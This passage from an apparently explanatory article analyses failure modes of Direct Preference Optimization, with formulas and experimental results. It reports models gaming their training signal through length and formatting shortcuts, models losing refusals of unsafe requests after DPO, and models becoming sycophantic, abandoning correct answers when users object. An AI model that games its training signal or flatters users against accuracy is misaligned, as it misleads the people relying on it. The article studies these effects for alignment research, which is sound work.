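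The losses may be mostly limited to skills that fine-tuning had just strengthened. In another experiment, the same researchers fine-tuned Mistral on the chosen dialogue answers and then applied DPO. The average score on a broad set of benchmarks rose from 58.3% to 62.0%, and the HellaSwag score from 77.3% to 82.0%. DPO thus left both models near 81% on HellaSwag, although one had started well above that and the other below. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) also reports mixed effects with Llama 3 8B. DPO raised the average score on standard tests by 4.6 points for the base model and 0.5 for the instruct model, but the instruct model lost between 2 and 5 points on three of the tests.

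## Why can DPO favour answers that nobody rated?

The DPO loss depends on the policy only through the difference between two log-probabilities, one for each answer in a pair. If both fall by the same amount, the loss stays the same. Since the policy's probabilities must sum to 1, the probability that the rated answers lose goes to answers that nobody rated, and the loss has no term for those.

### A lower loss with both answers less likely

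In the earlier example, the reference gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −36. Suppose training moves the policy to −42 and −58. The gap between the chosen and rejected answers rises from −4 to 16, so with β = 0.1 the margin is 2 and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.127. Yet the chosen answer is 7.4 times less likely than before training. A policy at −38 and −54 would have the same loss, but the chosen answer would be 7.4 times more likely than before training.

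An answer with a log-probability of −40 has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, so lowering it frees almost no probability for other answers. The larger shifts in probability happen at individual tokens. If training lowers one token's probability from 0.8 to 0.2, the other possible tokens at that position gain a total of 0.6, and each can lead to an answer that is not in the data.

### Many policies with the same loss

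Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) give a minimal example in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. A prompt has three possible answers. One labeller prefers the first to the second, another prefers the reverse, and nobody rates the third. If the reference gives the first two equal probability, the loss is lowest whenever the policy does too. The probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) meet this condition, and (0, 0, 1) meets it as a limit, since the logarithm of zero is undefined. Every policy between these two has the same loss.

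RLHF's KL penalty would differ between these policies, as in the earlier example of a shift to an unrated answer. RLHF could still shift probability to the third answer, but only if the reward model scored that answer highly enough to outweigh the extra penalty.

The same argument applies to real datasets. Each label fixes one difference between two log-ratios, and there are far more possible answers than labels, so most changes to the policy leave every labelled difference unchanged. The contradictory labels in the example are there only to keep the best margin finite. Fisch and colleagues show that without such labels, when no two pairs share an answer, a policy reaches the minimum loss whenever it gives the rejected answers zero probability and the chosen answers any probability above zero, however small.

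Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, reach a similar conclusion by another route. They show that the DPO loss also follows from a version of the RLHF objective whose penalty covers only the rated answers. In that version, moving probability to an unrated answer costs nothing. If the best unrated answer has reward r_max, the optimal probability of a rated answer is

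π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp((r(x, y) − r_max)/β − 1).

If some unrated answer is at least as good as the rated ones, the exponent is −1 or lower, so every rated answer drops to at most 1/e, or about 37%, of its reference probability. This condition is easy to meet because almost all possible answers are unrated.

The earlier example with answers A, B and C shows the difference. Their reference probabilities are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and β is 1. If labellers compare only A and B, the optimum of the altered objective gives the three answers probabilities of about 0.025, 0.054 and 0.921. The RLHF optimum gives them 0.215, 0.467 and 0.318. The margin of B over A is 1 in both policies, so they have the same DPO loss. On RLHF's full objective, however, the altered objective's optimum scores 0.03 and the RLHF optimum scores 0.84.

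The loss does not rule out a bad policy, but this does not prove that training will end at one. To see where training goes, Rafailov and colleagues built a toy language with 27 possible answers, each a sequence of three choices among three options. They trained a small recurrent network to imitate three of these sequences, then applied DPO with a single preference between two of them. They also tried IPO and SLiC, a loss that stops changing the policy once the margin reaches a fixed size.

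All three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the preference pair, and most of it went to a few of them. The pattern was similar at β = 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. In one DPO run the chosen sequence kept much of its probability, but results varied widely between runs. A single preference is extremely little data, but real preference datasets are also tiny compared with the number of possible answers. However, a large language model starts out far better at distinguishing plausible answers from implausible ones.

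### Why the chosen answer falls

Every DPO step pushes the chosen answer up and the rejected one down, so it may seem odd that the chosen answer falls at all. It can do so because both probabilities depend on the same weights. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the two log-probabilities. A small step changes them in proportion to

chosen: ‖g_w‖² − g_w · g_l
rejected: g_w · g_l − ‖g_l‖².

The first minus the second is ‖g_w − g_l‖², which is never negative, so the step never narrows the gap. But the chosen answer loses probability whenever g_w · g_l is larger than ‖g_w‖². This happens when the two gradients point in similar directions and the rejected answer's gradient is larger.

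In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use "likelihood displacement" to mean a fall in the chosen answers' average log-probability. To study it in the simplest setting, they trained on one prompt at a time, with single-token answers. Each prompt asked whether the model agrees with a statement. The table gives the chosen token's probability before DPO and at its lowest point during training, averaged over ten prompts.

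| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of chosen token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other spellings of "sure"; "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| OLMo 1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" after a space; "Yes" |
| Gemma 2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Other spellings of "no"; "yes", "Yeah" |

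In the first row the displacement is harmless, because the model still agrees with the statement. In the other rows, some of the probability went to tokens with the opposite meaning. Displacement also occurred when the researchers skipped supervised fine-tuning and when they used IPO. Because training used only one prompt and one token per answer, the cause cannot be conflicts between training examples or the complexity of long answers.

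DPO can favour answers that nobody rated because changing the scores of the chosen and rejected tokens also changes the scores of other tokens. The model's last layer represents the text so far as a list of numbers, called the hidden state, and has a similar list for each token. A token's score is the inner product of its list and the hidden state. When DPO adjusts the hidden state, it moves it in the direction of the chosen token's list minus the rejected token's list. Suppose each list has two numbers, the first measuring agreement and the second emphasis. The chosen token "No" is at (−1, 0), the rejected token "Never" is at (−2, 1), and "Yes", which nobody rated, is at (1, 0). "No" minus "Never" is (1, −1), and adding this to the hidden state changes the score of "No" by −1, of "Never" by −3 and of "Yes" by +1. This raises "No" relative to "Never", as the label requires, but also raises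 "Yes" relative to both.

For longer answers, the hidden states at each position matter too. Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score for each pair. If H_w and H_l are the sums of the hidden states over the chosen and rejected answers, the score is

H_w · H_l − ‖H_w‖²,

which has the same form as the condition on the gradients. They trained models on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with low, middling and high scores. The higher the score, the more probability the chosen answers lost, and on the lowest-scoring sets they gained. Two simpler measures of similarity, including the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, did not predict the losses.

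High scores were common when the rejected answer was longer. Hidden states for different answers nearly always have a positive inner product, so a longer rejected answer adds more positive terms to the score.

Lowering the probability of an already unlikely answer can also shift probability towards the token that was already most likely. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.099 and 0.001, and the third belongs to a rejected answer. A gradient step that lowers the third token's log-probability raises the other two tokens' scores in proportion to their current probabilities, by 0.9 and 0.099 for a step of size 1. The new probabilities are about 0.953, 0.047 and 0.0002. The second token has lost about half its probability, although no label applied to it.

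Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, observed this concentration, known as the squeezing effect, when they trained Pythia 410M on Anthropic's dialogue comparisons. Log-probability fell by 11.9 for chosen answers, 26.4 for rejected answers and 27.6 for answers unrelated to the comparison, while it rose by 5.9 for the model's most likely output. The model was very small and trained on the data five or six times, so larger models with shorter training may change much less.

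### Losing refusals by training on them

Displacement can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests, Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B, and tried to use DPO to make them refuse more. Each model wrote two answers to every request, following the standard DPO procedure. A judge model marked refusals as better than compliance, and a ranking model broke ties.

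On the training requests, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The drops were similar on held-out requests. For more than 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals, so most pairs resembled "No" against "Never". Training lowered the probability of both the chosen and rejected refusals, and compliant answers became more likely. The frozen reference did not prevent this, even though it was an exact copy of the starting policy and had generated all the answers.

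The most effective remedy was to discard all but the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores. Refusal rates then rose instead of falling. Most of the discarded pairs contained two refusals or two compliant answers. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but keeping more made refusals decline again. Adding an imitation loss on the chosen answers also prevented the decline, though it raised refusals less. Training on a separate set of answers, generated by a varied group of models and labelled by humans, caused no displacement either.

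Filtering by similarity suits this task because a refusal and a compliant answer are easy to tell apart. It is harder to apply where the useful comparisons are between nearly identical answers, such as two solutions to a mathematics problem that differ in one step. Displacement is also more likely to do harm there. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that several groups have found that models do worse at mathematics and reasoning after DPO, and that such problems have few correct answers. Probability that shifts away from a correct solution is therefore likely to go to a wrong one.

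### Penalising the fall

Pal and colleagues designed DPO-Positive in 2024 to stop chosen answers from losing probability. As Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) explain in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, it adds a term to the DPO loss that keeps the chosen answer's log-probability high relative to the reference's. The loss becomes

−log σ(β · [log(π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)) − log(π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)) − λ · max(0, log(π_ref(y_w | x)/π(y_w | x)))]).

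The last term is zero as long as the chosen answer is at least as likely as it was under the reference. In the worked pair, the chosen answer's log-probability has fallen by 2, so the term is 2λ. With λ = 10, it cancels the gain of 20, and the loss returns to 0.693.

The term also lets the reference change the direction of a pair's update, whereas in ordinary DPO the reference changes only the size. While the chosen answer is below its reference probability, the upward push on it is 1 + λ times as strong as the downward push on the rejected answer. With λ = 10, the chosen answer's probability would fall only if the inner product of the two answers' gradients exceeded 11‖g_w‖².

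Other methods limit how far the rejected answer can drop. Mouiche and Bahi multiply the rejected answer's log-ratio by a factor that shrinks as the answer becomes unlikely. In their Pythia experiment, chosen answers fell by 11.9 under DPO but rose by 1.2 to 1.3 with this change, while unrelated answers fell by only 1.4 to 3.9. The margin grew by about 8.5 to 8.9, compared with 14.5 under DPO. IPO, which has a finite target, reached a similar margin, and its chosen answers fell by only about 1. Much of the damage under DPO therefore came from widening margins further than these alternatives did.

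Pipano and colleagues instead change the measure of distance from which they derive the loss. If t is the policy's probability for an answer divided by the reference's, their implicit reward is β · log(t)/t in place of β · log t. Dividing by t makes the reward fall more steeply as an answer becomes less likely. With β = 0.1 and the chosen answer unchanged, the rejected answer's log-probability needs to fall by only 2.2 to produce a margin of 2, compared with 20 in DPO. On Llama 3 8B, the method reduced displacement and performed about as well as DPO.

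*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) penalises any change in the combined probability of the chosen and rejected answers, using the typical probability per token so that length matters less. Training can then shift probability from the rejected answer to the chosen one, but shifting it to unrated answers raises the loss. Relative to the original losses, the method raised Llama 3.1 8B's AlpacaEval 2 scores by more than 20% and its general benchmark scores by more than 9%.

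### When a fall is expected

A falling chosen answer is not always a fault. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues show that some fall is a normal result of moving away from the reference. Averaged over answers that the reference itself would write, the implicit reward is

E[β · log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x))] = −β · KL(π_ref ‖ π).

The average log-ratio of policy to reference probabilities, taken over the reference's answers, is negative whenever the policy differs from the reference. Suppose the reference gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each and the policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The log-ratios are 0.59 and −1.61, so their average is −0.51, even though the first answer has become more likely.

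Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the chosen answers before DPO. Those answers then resemble its typical output, so their average log-ratio should fall as the policy moves away from it. The researchers observed this when they trained a Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts. When they skipped the fine-tuning, the implicit rewards of the chosen answers stayed above zero.

This argument explains why chosen answers can lose probability on average, but not where that probability goes. Rafailov and colleagues warn that running DPO after such fine-tuning lowers the probability of all the data in favour of "extrapolated responses", and that this could cause overfitting. Fine-tuning cannot be the only cause, because the single-token experiments showed displacement without it.

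A moderate fall in the probability of the chosen answers can accompany better output. In the *Scaling Laws* experiments on summaries, win rates first rose as the chosen answers became less likely, then declined. Shi and colleagues found the same pattern in chat models of 7 and 35 billion parameters, which they trained with DPO, IPO and a hinge loss at six settings each. They used a reward model to compare the models' answers to 433 varied prompts with those of GPT-3.5 Turbo and other systems. Models that gave the chosen answers intermediate probabilities did better than those that made the chosen answers most likely and the rejected ones least likely.

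Shi and colleagues attribute the early gains to diversity. Models used more varied wording across prompts when they gave the chosen answers less probability, but recalled facts better in two question-answering tests when they gave those answers more. How much probability the chosen answers should get therefore depends partly on whether developers need accurate recall or varied writing.

They also propose two warning signs that developers can monitor during training. The first is a fall in the entropy of the ten most likely next tokens after an initial rise. Entropy rises as the tokens of the chosen answer lose some of their lead over the alternatives, and falls once other tokens have overtaken them and begun to dominate. In the DPO and IPO runs, this turning point often coincided with the peak in win rate. The second is a fall in the ten tokens' combined probability, which means that the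 model is more likely to pick one of the many less likely tokens in its vocabulary. This fall accompanied declining quality in the hinge-loss runs.

A fall in an answer's total log-probability can also come from very few tokens, like the extreme cases that Liu and colleagues found at small β. Im and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after DPO and found that most tokens' log-ratios lay between −2.5 and 2.5, but the lowest in an answer was typically around −10. They suggest that this is why DPO can improve a model's writing while lowering the probability of the chosen answers.

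### Vocabulary collapse

In extreme cases, the lost probability gathers on a single irrelevant token, which the model then repeats. Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, traced this failure to a shift in the model's hidden states. Their main loss ranks a list of answers by average log-probability per token and, unlike DPO, uses no reference model. Llama 2 7B, trained with this loss on ranked answers about driving situations, put the best answer first in 99.5% of 600 unseen lists. But 89% of the probability that other tokens had lost went to one token, "textt", and 96% of the model's sampled answers degenerated. Fourteen of 17 base models collapsed under this loss, some onto forms of one word, such as "crash".

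During training, the hidden states moved by nearly the same amount in the same direction at every position, in both chosen and rejected answers. In four collapsing runs, this shared shift lowered the scores of both answers by 15 to 65 per token but changed the margin between them by only 0.2 to 2.7. Because the loss depends on the margin, it did little to limit the shift.

The last layer turns a shift in the hidden state into changes in token scores, and one token may gain far more than the rest. The tokens that took over had typically started 17 to 39 log units behind the model's preferred ones. In the runs that Li and colleagues tracked, a token took over only after the shift had added more to its score than the preferred token's lead.

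They confirmed that the shift was the cause by adding it to an untrained copy of the model, which then produced the same token on every held-out prompt. Random shifts of the same size did not do this. When they subtracted half of the shift's effect from a collapsed model's token scores, its share of degenerate answers on 60 prompts fell from 100% to zero.

DPO also produced a shift, but it was smaller, and DPO did not collapse. The table compares losses on UltraFeedback pairs with Llama 2 7B. A reward model scored the wins against the starting model. "Demand" is the lead per token at which a pair's weight falls to about 1% of its value at zero margin.

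| Loss | Training length | Demand | Degenerate answers | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking | Standard | 42 | 99% | 25% |
| Per-token ranking with a reference model | Standard | 42 | 99% | 26% |
| SimPO, all weights trained | Standard | 2.4 | 0.7% | 10% |
| SimPO, all weights trained | Triple | 2.4 | 80% | 7% |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | Standard | 0.3 | 3% | 68% |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | Triple | 0.3 | 1% | 66% |

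Li and colleagues conclude that DPO's protection does not come from its reference model, because adding one to the per-token loss made almost no difference. The reference adds a fixed offset to each pair's margin. With or without that offset, a shift that moves both answers' log-probabilities together leaves the margin almost unchanged. DPO is safer because it sums log-probabilities over the whole answer. This spreads the margin at which training nearly stops over many tokens, so the margin needed per token is roughly 5/(β · |y|), where |y| is the number of tokens in an answer. With β = 0.1 and answers of 182 tokens, the average in these data, that is about 0.3 per token.

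By the same formula, β = 0.01 gives 2.7, slightly more than SimPO's 2.4. DPO may therefore not be as safe at the smaller values of β, where some models scored best on benchmarks, as it is at β = 0.1. However, the SimPO runs in the table started from base models. When Li and colleagues started from a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, SimPO did not collapse even after triple the training, though its answers got worse.

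Penalties on the answers' probabilities did not remove the problem under the per-token ranking loss. After triple training on the driving data, one token still received 81% of the lost probability with DPO-Positive's penalty and 78% with the penalty that Im and colleagues propose. Li and colleagues had more success by subtracting the shift when computing the rejected answers' scores and penalising its size, its effect on token scores, or both. In the four base models they tested, no single token then received more than 20% of the lost probability, and the models still ranked 94–96% of held-out pairs correctly.

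## Does reward hacking occur without a reward model?

DPO has no separate reward model with errors for the policy to exploit. Even so, the quality of DPO-trained models rises and then falls as they move away from the reference, much as it does in RLHF. These models also pick up habits, such as writing at length, that help predict the labels without improving the answers.

### The pattern in RLHF

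Measuring over-optimisation requires quality ratings for very many answers, which would be expensive to collect from people. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton) therefore used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring one as chosen. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against one of the smaller models and tracked how the gold model scored the policy's answers.

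They optimised in two ways. One was PPO without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the unchanged policy and keeps the one that the small reward model scores highest. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score, counted from zero at the start, followed these curves:

best-of-n: d · (a − b · d)

PPO: d · (a − b · log d)

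The researchers fitted a and b to each method and reward model. The PPO curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), where the gold score equals b · d. If a = 1 and b = 0.4, the score peaks at 1.8 when the KL divergence is about 20, and falls back to zero at about 148. Larger reward models had a smaller b. With b = 0.3 and the same a, the peak would rise to 3.1 and move to a divergence of about 106.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, where the divergence is about 6, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, where the divergence is about 10. More preference data raised the gold score, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

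Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extrapolation, as the policy starts to write text unlike anything in the reward model's training data. Random errors in the reward model probably do not explain it. If the score were true quality plus independent, well-behaved noise, optimisation would select partly for noise, but quality would keep rising, though by less than the score.

In these experiments, adding a KL penalty to PPO raised the small reward model's score at any given divergence but did not raise the gold score. The penalty also made training settle at a smaller divergence, which Gao and colleagues compare to early stopping. They warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings. Their experiment leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want, because it treats the gold model's scores as the truth.

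### What the term can mean for DPO

In RLHF, the policy can exploit the errors of a fixed reward model. DPO's implicit reward changes with every update, and the policy is always optimal for it, so there is no independent score to exploit. For this reason, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) say that reward hacking is not well defined for direct alignment algorithms such as DPO.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), nevertheless treats DPO as a possible cause of reward hacking. To apply the term to DPO, one has to identify a proxy outside the policy.

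The natural candidate is the preference data. The policy does well on this stand-in when its margins agree with the labels, and it hacks the stand-in when it achieves this through features that do not make answers better. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) analyses this with a simplified policy in which an answer's log-probability is, up to a constant for each prompt, a weighted sum of its features. Some features, such as correctness, determine the preference, while others merely accompany it in the training data. For such a policy, the margin is

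β · Σ (policy's weight − reference's weight) · (feature in chosen answer − feature in rejected answer), summed over all features.

If chosen answers tend to contain more bullet points, the policy can lower the loss by favouring bullet points more than the reference does, because this widens the margin on most pairs. Favouring correctness more would lower the loss in the same way. The reference determines how strongly the policy favours each feature at the start of training, but not which of these preferences should change.

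If the preference data is treated as the stand-in, overfitting and reward hacking are closely related. Gao and colleagues describe overfitting as a case where the stand-in is the score on a finite sample. The two still differ because new pairs from the same source expose overfitting but not a consistent flaw in the labels.

Limited preference data also restrict how much any method can gain. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a limit on the average improvement in true quality over the starting policy:

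improvement ≤ s · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where s is the standard deviation of answer quality, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a given prompt. If p = 0.01 and M = 100,000, the logarithm is 7.6, so moving further than a divergence of 7.6 cannot raise the limit. With ten times as many comparisons, the logarithm is 9.9, and the limit rises by only 14%.

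The proof holds however the policy uses the comparisons, so it does not depend on a reward model. It assumes that the qualities of different answers are independent, but a language model can learn about one answer from another. Aouad and colleagues found that the form of the law fitted well in tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. Those tests used separate reward models, not DPO.

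### Over-optimisation in DPO, IPO and SLiC

Rafailov and colleagues looked for over-optimisation in DPO by repeating Gao's measurements with win rates in place of gold scores. They fine-tuned Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, then trained them on 92,000 preference pairs with DPO, IPO or SLiC. They tried seven values of β for each combination of model size and training method. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset.

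Under all three losses, win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. In the runs with the 6.9-billion-parameter model that allowed large divergences, win rates usually peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data, or about 180 training steps. The summaries then got worse as the divergence kept growing. Repeated exposure to the same pairs cannot have caused this early decline, since the model had not yet seen any pair twice.

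The smallest model did worst, moving furthest from the reference at a given β and starting to over-optimise almost immediately. The largest model was less prone to over-optimisation. IPO restrained the policy better than DPO or SLiC, and with IPO the largest model showed little or no over-optimisation. This fits IPO's finite target margin, which is 1 in the version that Rafailov and colleagues used. Under DPO, a pair with that margin still has a weight of 0.27.

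Gao's formula for PPO also fitted these win rates, with about half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in the square root of the divergence fitted about equally well, and each win rate, based on 256 comparisons, has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The data are therefore stronger evidence that win rates rise and then fall than they are for any exact formula. The researchers saw a similar pattern when they trained Gemma 2 2B on Anthropic's dialogue comparisons, so the result is less likely to be peculiar to Pythia or to summaries.

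Developers could not have detected the decline from the usual training statistics. For DPO and SLiC, the implicit reward's accuracy in ranking pairs had little or no relation to the win rate. IPO showed a weak positive relation, but only because larger models did better on both measures, and it disappeared among models of the same size. The loss was no better than ranking accuracy at predicting the win rate.

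A policy can rank pairs well and write badly because the loss leaves the probabilities of unrated answers largely undetermined. Rafailov and colleagues offer a further explanation based on token rewards. The value of an unfinished answer depends on every possible next token, including tokens that never appear in the data, and the formula for it is

V = β · log Σ exp(Q/β), summed over the possible next tokens,

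where Q is the estimated value of continuing with a given token. When β is small, V is close to the largest Q. Suppose three tokens all have a true value of 1, but the model wrongly estimates the third at 2. With β = 1, the third token gets 58% of the probability. With β = 0.1, it gets more than 99.99%. A loosely tied policy would therefore be more vulnerable to a single overestimate. The researchers did not test directly whether this happens in language models.

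### Length

Length is the best-documented feature that DPO exploits. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia 2.8B on the same two kinds of data, dialogue and summaries. Chosen answers were only slightly longer than rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens against 75.7 for dialogue and 37.9 against 35.2 for summaries. The DPO-trained models greatly exaggerated this difference, writing answers about twice as long as those in the data, and the answers were longer when β was smaller.

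To correct for length, the researchers subtract α · |y| from the reward in RLHF's objective, where |y| is the number of tokens and α sets the price of each token. The optimal policy becomes

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp((r(x, y) − α · |y|)/β) / Z(x).

Solving for r and substituting it into the Bradley–Terry model, as in the derivation of DPO, gives the loss

−log σ(margin + α · (|y_w| − |y_l|)).

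In the earlier worked example, the chosen answer had 50 tokens and the rejected one 30. With α = 0.05, the length term is 1, so the pair's starting weight is 0.27 instead of 0.5. If the lengths were swapped, it would be 0.73. Training therefore gives less weight to choices that length might explain than to those where the shorter answer was preferred. Like the reference's gap, the length term changes only the size of each pair's update.

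The correction brought answers close to the length of the fine-tuned starting model's, without significantly changing the win rates GPT-4 gave them. That is a good result, because GPT-4 favours long answers, which gave the uncorrected models an advantage. When Park and colleagues compared models with similar answer lengths, the corrected ones had win rates up to 20% higher on dialogue and 15% higher on summaries.

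In a run on the dialogue data with β = 0.1, ordinary DPO nearly doubled the length of answers within the first tenth of a pass through the data. Its win rate peaked at that point, while length and divergence kept growing. With the correction, the win rate improved throughout two passes. The final model beat the uncorrected one, with answers almost half as long and less than 40% of the divergence. Park and colleagues suspect that ordinary DPO quickly learns to write longer answers, which the judge scores more highly, and then fails to learn subtler aspects of quality.

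On the labelled training answers, the implicit reward had little or no correlation with length, but on answers that the trained policy wrote, length explained 30–46% of the variation in the implicit reward. Park and colleagues conclude that DPO, like RLHF, fails by extrapolating to text outside the training data. However, some of this correlation would arise even without a length bias. For answers sampled from the policy, the average log-ratio at each token is a KL divergence, which is never negative, so the total tends to grow with length.

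A flaw in the DPO loss may add to the effect of the data. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that DPO's optimisation is itself sensitive to length. A modified loss that reduces this sensitivity shortened answers by 10–40% and improved performance.

Correcting for length did not end over-optimisation. When Rafailov and colleagues applied Park's correction to the 2.8-billion-parameter summariser, its win rate still rose and then fell as the divergence grew. The corrected model did better than ordinary DPO on length-adjusted win rates but worse on unadjusted ones over part of the range, and the researchers suggest that the correction might even aggravate over-optimisation. The steady improvement in Park's dialogue run may therefore not carry over to other tasks. The length penalty acts on only one known feature, and the policy can still exploit others.

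### Formatting

An answer's formatting can reveal which model wrote it, and sometimes that is enough to predict the label. Some developers save the cost of a judge by always taking the chosen answer from a larger model and the rejected one from a smaller model of the same family. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, show what can go wrong. If the larger model uses some feature in a share p_c of its answers and the smaller one in a share p_r, a rule that looks only at that feature identifies the chosen answer with accuracy

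½ + ½ · |p_c − p_r|.

If the larger model uses bold type in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, the rule is right 75% of the time. Collecting more answers from the same two models does not reduce this figure. The overall shares can also hide the problem, because the larger model might use more bold type than the smaller one in mathematics and less in code.

The researchers took the preference data for OLMo 2 1B, in which an AI judge ranked answers from many models, and replaced those answers with ones from single pairs of models. The table shows how often the chosen answer was the longer one.

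| Chosen answer from | Rejected answer from | Chosen is longer | Median difference (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many models, with a judge | Many models, with a judge | 55% | 64 |
| Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 0.6B | 81% | 524 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Gemma 2 9B | 87% | 723 |
| OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 1B | 48% | 0 |

Training the fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B on the original data raised its average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while training it on answers from single pairs of models lowered the score by 0.1 points on average. Yet across the models Curci and colleagues trained, the implicit reward agreed with the labels about 27% more often on the single-pair data. They define reward hacking in DPO as an improvement in margins and ranking accuracy without a matching gain on benchmarks. This definition would also cover overfitting, but the shortcut here is a consistent difference between two models, so it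 would also work on new pairs of answers from those models.

Length cannot be the only shortcut, because the OLMo pairs barely differed in length and still gave poor results. The researchers gave a simple classifier only the formatting features of answers to school mathematics problems, such as bold type and hash signs. It ranked a chosen answer above a rejected one 83% of the time for one pair of models and 100% of the time for another.

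They did not remove the formatting differences and retrain, so the evidence that formatting caused the poor results is indirect. In a related test, they drew answers from nine models instead of two, still without a judge. Using more models makes any one model's style a less reliable clue to the label. Average benchmark scores improved for three of the four models they trained, but remained well below the results with judged data. They used a version of DPO that divides log-ratios by answer length, but this was not enough to prevent the problem.

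DPO does not always produce such symptoms. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports no consistent sign of reward hacking after repeated rounds of DPO, since scores for mathematics, general knowledge and truthfulness stayed roughly stable. Tests like these can detect lost skills but could miss a habit of writing long or flattering answers.

### Sycophancy

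Sycophancy, the tendency to put agreeing with users ahead of accuracy, can also come from preference training. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, measured it in OLMo 3 7B, an open model whose developers published each stage of its training. They asked 1,000 factual questions that the model first answered correctly, then objected with messages such as "That's wrong!" The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% of the time after DPO. Later reinforcement learning hardly changed this rate.

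Nothing in the preference data openly rewarded sycophancy. Only 11 of about 260,000 examples involved a user correcting a fact, and in those both answers complied with a reasonable request. But in almost half the data, Qwen3 32B wrote every chosen answer and Qwen3 0.6B wrote every rejected one. The larger model was 22.5 times as sycophantic. Training on that part alone gave a sycophancy rate of 35%, which fell to 0.6% when the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected labels. Across 15 models trained on answers from different pairs of source models, the ratio of the two source models' sycophancy rates explained about three quarters of the variation in the trained models' rates.

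The mathematics of DPO explains how this can happen. If one model writes all the chosen answers and another all the rejected ones, the implicit reward that best predicts the labels is log(p_chosen(y)/p_rejected(y)), where each p is the probability of the answer under that source model. The optimal policy is then proportional to

π_ref(y | x) · [p_chosen(y | x)/p_rejected(y | x)]^(1/β).

Suppose the two source models differ only in how often their answers contain one feature, which appears in 20% of the chosen model's answers and 10% of both the rejected model's and the reference model's. With β = 1, the optimal policy produces the feature in 20% of its answers. The figure rises to 36% with β = 0.5 and 99.7% with β = 0.1. DPO can thus make a feature far more common than it is in either source model. Real training stops long before this optimum, but the direction of the effect matches the experiments.

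A reference model did not prevent the transfer. Blank and colleagues repeated the training with six other preference losses, including SimPO and ORPO, which have no reference model, and IPO, which has one. All six gave sycophancy rates at least as high as DPO's. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers increased sycophancy by less than half as much as DPO did, so the contrast between chosen and rejected answers matters more than the chosen answers alone. Removing up to 60,000 suspect examples had little effect, which suggests that the signal was spread thinly across the dataset.

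Not all preference data teach sycophancy. Tülu 3's developers built their preference data with a judge and a pool of models, and their 8-billion-parameter model became slightly less sycophantic after DPO. Its sycophancy rate more than doubled when Blank and colleagues retrained it on Qwen3 answers. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) reports only small differences for parts of the Tülu 3 preference data, some positive and some negative.

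The evidence from human labels is also mixed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of human comparisons and found that preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average. But ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that most earlier evidence on RLHF is observational and cannot separate the reward model's effect from the optimisation's. The label-swapping experiment is stronger evidence because it changed the preferences while keeping the prompts and answers the same.

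### Online training after DPO

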